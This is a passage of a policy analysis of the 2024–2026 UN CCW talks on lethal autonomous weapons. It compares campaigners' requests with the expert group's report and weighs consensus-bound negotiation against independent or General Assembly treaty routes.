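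The British government describes its position differently. When asked in October 2024 whether the government supported a treaty, a defence minister said it was "working constructively and proactively" to fulfil the group's mandate. Its policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Minor had welcomed this policy in 2023 but asked for more detail.

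In September 2026, the week after the group finished, the British delegation "warmly" welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that would build on it, "command broad support" and preserve the consensus. It did not mention negotiations or a treaty, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France also wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, but it said at the same meeting that this could be a mandate to negotiate, so a wish for consensus does not fully explain why Britain left negotiations out.

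### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The table compares Article 36's requests with the group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 and with the final report.

| Request | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | "Functionally integrated" weapons and components | Weapons and components "operating together", capable of killing |
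| Meaningful human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Users who understand the weapon | Testing, guidance and training | Use and effects that "can be understood" |
| Ban on uncontrollable systems | Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | No such ban; restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law |
| Ban on systems that target people | None; states should restrict use to "military objects" | None |
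| Human rights law | No explicit mention; "international law, in particular IHL" | No explicit mention; law applicable in armed conflict |

The definition came closest to what Article 36 wanted. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording, "operating together", could cover a loose network in which different sensors, computers and weapons combine from one attack to the next. The chair thought it meant the same as the old wording. If Sari is right, the definition meets Article 36's concern about dispersed systems, but states may have to carry out weapons reviews of equipment that is not itself a weapon.

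The definition also refers to loss of life, which Article 36 had considered unnecessary. This matters less than it might, because the chair stated on record that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, he added that a system still counts as autonomous if people give it only a category of targets and it picks the objects itself. This closely resembles the idea of a target profile. However, the chair described the original draft as a synthesis of states' proposals and thanked civil society only in general terms, so the similarity does not show that Article 36 influenced the wording.

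States weakened the language on human control in the final months. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The final wording attaches "human" only to "judgment". The chair had moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening session on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The evening consultations at the March session had taken place without civil society.

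Türkiye stated before the adoption that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant, direct control at every phase. The point about constant control need not conflict with Article 36's position, since it had asked for a human judgement on each attack, not constant supervision. The point about legal standards is a more serious problem for Article 36, which wanted a treaty to add a standard that existing law does not state.

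The request that users understand their weapons was also weakened. On 3 September the chair said he had changed the draft to ensure only that a system "can be understood", because understanding itself is difficult to ensure. A commander could comply with that wording without understanding the weapon. Norway said afterwards that the report listed only some of the measures needed for human control, and the ICRC said the report lacked specific operational guidance for people who develop and use the weapons.

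Several other provisions disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The chair himself removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. These were substantial losses for Article 36, which wanted to stop both the development and the use of weapons that nobody can control.

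The report contains neither of the two bans as Minor had proposed them. The December draft came close to the second by prohibiting the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The final text left this rule out, which Brazil and the ICRC both regretted. The first ban had less support in the drafts. Article 36's early-2025 comments refer to a provision limiting the weapons' targets to objects that are military "by nature", which would have ruled out targeting people. By August 2026 the ICRC was asking states to add such a limit and an outright ban on targeting people (ICRC 2026).

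Docherty told the group that this ban could wait for negotiations, and the ICRC likewise said that states should settle it during negotiations and not delay them over it. On 3 December 2026, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

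## Can a forum bound by consensus make these rules, and what are the alternatives?

In 2012, two years before the CCW first met on autonomous weapons, Nash and Moyes wrote in their openDemocracy essay *Restarting disarmament* that its consensus practice "effectively gives a veto to any one state". They also objected to the time it took up, because the UN's disarmament bodies meet throughout the year and officials who have to attend them have little time left for talks that might achieve more.

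Nash and Moyes wanted governments that favoured a rule to meet separately and write a treaty without the rest. The treaty would leave out some important states, but they expected it to change public discussion of the weapon, so that even those states would have to justify using it. They conceded that a separate process takes a lot of money and effort and is hard to start while the regular meetings continue. Those meetings have been an obstacle with autonomous weapons, because the states most likely to lead a separate process have been sending delegations to the CCW talks since 2014.

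### The landmine and cluster munitions treaties

Nash and Moyes could point to two successful examples, both of which began with a CCW Review Conference that disappointed the states wanting a ban. The First Review Conference tightened the rules on landmines but did not forbid them. According to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), 75 states then met in Ottawa in October 1996, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return to sign a ban by the end of 1997. The states finished the text in September 1997.

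In 2006 the Third Review Conference could not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, and on its last day Norway announced that it would start talks of its own. These became the Oslo Process, and 107 states adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Nash coordinated the campaign for the treaty, and Moyes led the campaign's work on the treaty's definitions.

In both processes, states had to commit to a treaty before they could take full part in the final negotiations. A two-thirds majority could settle matters of substance, though nobody ever had to call a vote. Human Rights Watch credits the voting rule with stopping a minority from weakening the cluster munitions treaty. That is probably right, because a government that disliked a clause could not block it alone and had to win others over. In the landmine talks, the United States asked for a geographic exception, failed to get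 it and stayed out of the treaty. But the entry condition may have mattered just as much, since it discouraged states that opposed a ban from joining the negotiations.

The Oslo Process also put pressure on the CCW. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who co-chaired the campaign's coalition, wrote in *The Oslo process* (2007) that the prospect of a treaty elsewhere had shocked several states, including India and the United States, into trying to revive talks in Geneva. In November 2007 the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. Goose expected little from this, and the talks collapsed in 2011 without a protocol. A mandate that includes the word "negotiate" therefore doesn't guarantee a result.

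Goose also complained that Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland were supporting the Oslo Process while still calling the CCW the "most appropriate forum". All four later joined the cluster munitions treaty, so a government that prefers the CCW may still sign a treaty made elsewhere.

### What Nash and his colleagues said about the forum

Nash was much more positive about the CCW when he spoke there. In April 2016 he called it "the body tasked with prohibiting and restricting weapons deemed unacceptable", and he thought it significant that all the most advanced weapons producers were taking part. He asked for a Group of Governmental Experts that would work towards a legally binding instrument. Nash is not known to have proposed leaving the CCW in any floor statement from 2015 or 2016. In April 2015 Boillot suggested the Human Rights Council as an additional venue, and that same week Article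 36 also called for the coming CCW Review Conference to agree a mandate to negotiate.

Nash may still have held his 2012 view. States had chosen the CCW for this subject, and an observer who wants something from them has little to gain by telling them they chose the wrong forum. The formal expert group he was asking for also did not exist yet.

By the end of 2024, that group had been meeting for seven years. That December, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that set up two days of informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject, a year earlier, had only asked the Secretary-General for a report. His former colleagues at Article 36 welcomed the new talks in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024) because delegates could discuss ethics and human rights, which the CCW was neglecting, and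 because Caribbean and Pacific states could attend even if they had not joined the CCW or had no mission in Geneva.

Article 36 thought that states already agreed on enough to begin negotiating, though it did not expect two days of talks to produce a treaty. It expected a minority of states to keep using consensus to prevent any real result. It concluded that negotiations "will have to be launched in a forum other than the CCW", either through the General Assembly or in a standalone process. It also warned that the CCW's parties could keep renewing their discussions under different names indefinitely.

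Some governments wanted to prevent such a move. In May 2025, at talks in New York, Britain helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW the "best opportunity to make progress" on these weapons. Article 36 said the statement's real purpose was to stop states discussing the subject outside Geneva. The words it quoted do not show this, but Britain's refusal that September to join the call for negotiations in the CCW makes the claim more plausible.

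Minor took a more flexible line in November 2025, this time writing for the wider campaign, Stop Killer Robots. In *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), she described how the CCW's annual meeting had shrunk to half an hour of administrative decisions after the parties struggled to find a country willing to chair it. She still thought the Convention was worth defending, but wrote that a binding instrument was "ultimately more important than the forum" and that states should consider all their options for starting negotiations in 2026.

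### Three routes to a treaty

| Route | Decision rule | Likely participants | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Consensus | The CCW's 128 parties, including Russia and the United States | Blinding lasers (1995); explosive remnants of war (2003) |
| Independent treaty process | Two-thirds majority on substance, if states copy the earlier processes | States that commit to a treaty in advance | Landmines (1997); cluster munitions (2008) |
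| General Assembly process | A vote to begin; two-thirds majority on substance at the negotiating conference | Any UN member, though opponents may stay away | Nuclear weapons (2017) |

The treaty banning nuclear weapons is the model for negotiating through the General Assembly. After a consensus conference failed in 2015, 138 states voted to set up a working group, and the next year 123 voted to convene negotiations. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks. The treaty was adopted with one state voting against it and another abstaining.

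States can also use the Assembly later. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which states had negotiated by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by vote the following week. For autonomous weapons, states would negotiate a complete text first and take it to the Assembly only if one of them blocked it.

An independent process would give campaigners the most access. In the Oslo Process they had almost the same standing as governments, except that they could not formally propose wording or adopt the treaty. But they were excluded from the closed meetings that settled the text of the nuclear treaty. Article 36 therefore has an interest in the choice of forum beyond wanting a strong treaty.

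### The case for staying in the CCW

The best reason to stay in the CCW is that China, Israel, Russia and the United States are all parties to it. A treaty without them might mostly bind countries that had no plans to use these weapons in the ways it forbade. A military power that loses a vote on a weapon it considers essential can refuse to sign, but in the CCW it has to argue its case and may accept a modest limit it would reject elsewhere. Article 36 accepted part of this argument in 2024, when it said a treaty would need the states that had military interests in autonomy but were open to new rules.

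The CCW has also made law with these powers taking part. But neither the laser protocol nor the 2003 protocol, which mostly concerns clearing up after a war, required a major power to give up a weapon it was already using in war. Campaigners said in 2026 that autonomous weapons had reached the battlefield in Ukraine, so the comparison with lasers is weaker than it was at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014.

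China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Human Rights Watch replies that such treaties stigmatise a weapon even among states that have not joined. By its 2022 figures, members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, and there were no reports that any member had used the weapons since the treaty's adoption. Many of the 47 countries that still had stocks and had not joined were phasing them out. Goose had predicted in 2007 that most states would not risk the political consequences of flouting a ban.

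The evidence is good for members but much weaker for the major powers outside the treaty. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, and the United States began supplying them to the Ukrainian army in 2023.

Members can also leave a treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were withdrawing from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which borders all five and never joined. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. These withdrawals suggest that a state may not keep to a ban when it fears an enemy that is not bound by it, and a government could have the same fear about autonomous weapons. They are a weaker argument for the CCW, which never managed to ban these mines. The five are also a small share of the landmine treaty's more than 160 members.

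Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatize. Investigators can photograph an unexploded bomblet as evidence, but a drone that picked its own target may look the same as one that a soldier steered, and only its software or records would show the difference. A treaty from any forum would need a way to establish how a target was chosen.

The major powers could also take part in the negotiations, weaken a protocol and then decline to join it, so their participation does not guarantee that they will be bound. The case for staying in the forum therefore depends on whether they are willing to agree to anything substantial.

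### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference tested whether a forum bound by consensus could make these rules. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a new protocol over 25 days in 2027 and finishing a draft that year. These governments asked the CCW first, even though they knew the alternatives well. Austria, Ireland and Mexico had been in the core groups behind the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons treaties, and Belgium, Brazil and New Zealand had each been in one of those groups.

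Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee handling the question, proposed a slower timetable with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states abstained. Although few states opposed it, the resolution sent the question back to a forum where Russia or the United States could block it alone.

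In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported on the resistance of the United States and Russia during the expert group's last session in September. Both countries preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). By Thursday evening, however, all the operative parts of the proposed mandate were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The organisers of the Oslo Process had avoided bracketed texts so that objections would not automatically stay in the text. They wrote the drafts themselves and took in suggestions after each meeting.

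Løvold followed the changes to the text through the last night. The states that wanted a treaty first gave up the firm commitment to a protocol and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", then gave up the presumption as well. At about two in the morning the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but both were gone by half past three, after Russia reportedly objected. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

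Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of what Russia said in private is second-hand. Still, in the events he describes, the majority made one concession after another and could never call a vote.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 and left its legal force undecided. This goes slightly further than before, since they had told the expert group to "elaborate" only "possible measures" in 2021 and to formulate "elements of an instrument" in 2023. The new mandate could still lead to a protocol, but Russia and the United States would both have to accept it.

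Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots criticized the "watered-down mandate". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concluded that states serious about such rules would now have to pursue them elsewhere.

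In September 2025, Article 36 thought it "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument. This was close to what happened, although the forecast covered several outcomes and was easy to satisfy. In 2024, Article 36 had been more pessimistic, predicting that consensus would keep preventing any substantive result. That was a little too strong, since the expert group did at least agree on a definition in September 2026.

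States can also start negotiations without leaving the Convention. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65 parties. By the campaign's count, 66 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. That is only one more than needed, and some of those governments may want negotiations only if everybody agrees to them. The campaign also did not explain how such a conference would make decisions, so opponents could attend and demand consensus there too.

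The other possibility is for a government to announce its own process, as Norway did in 2006. No state is known to have done so at the Review Conference in November 2026. Any that does will have to find money and diplomats for it while the CCW talks continue until 2028, the difficulty Nash and Moyes described in 2012.
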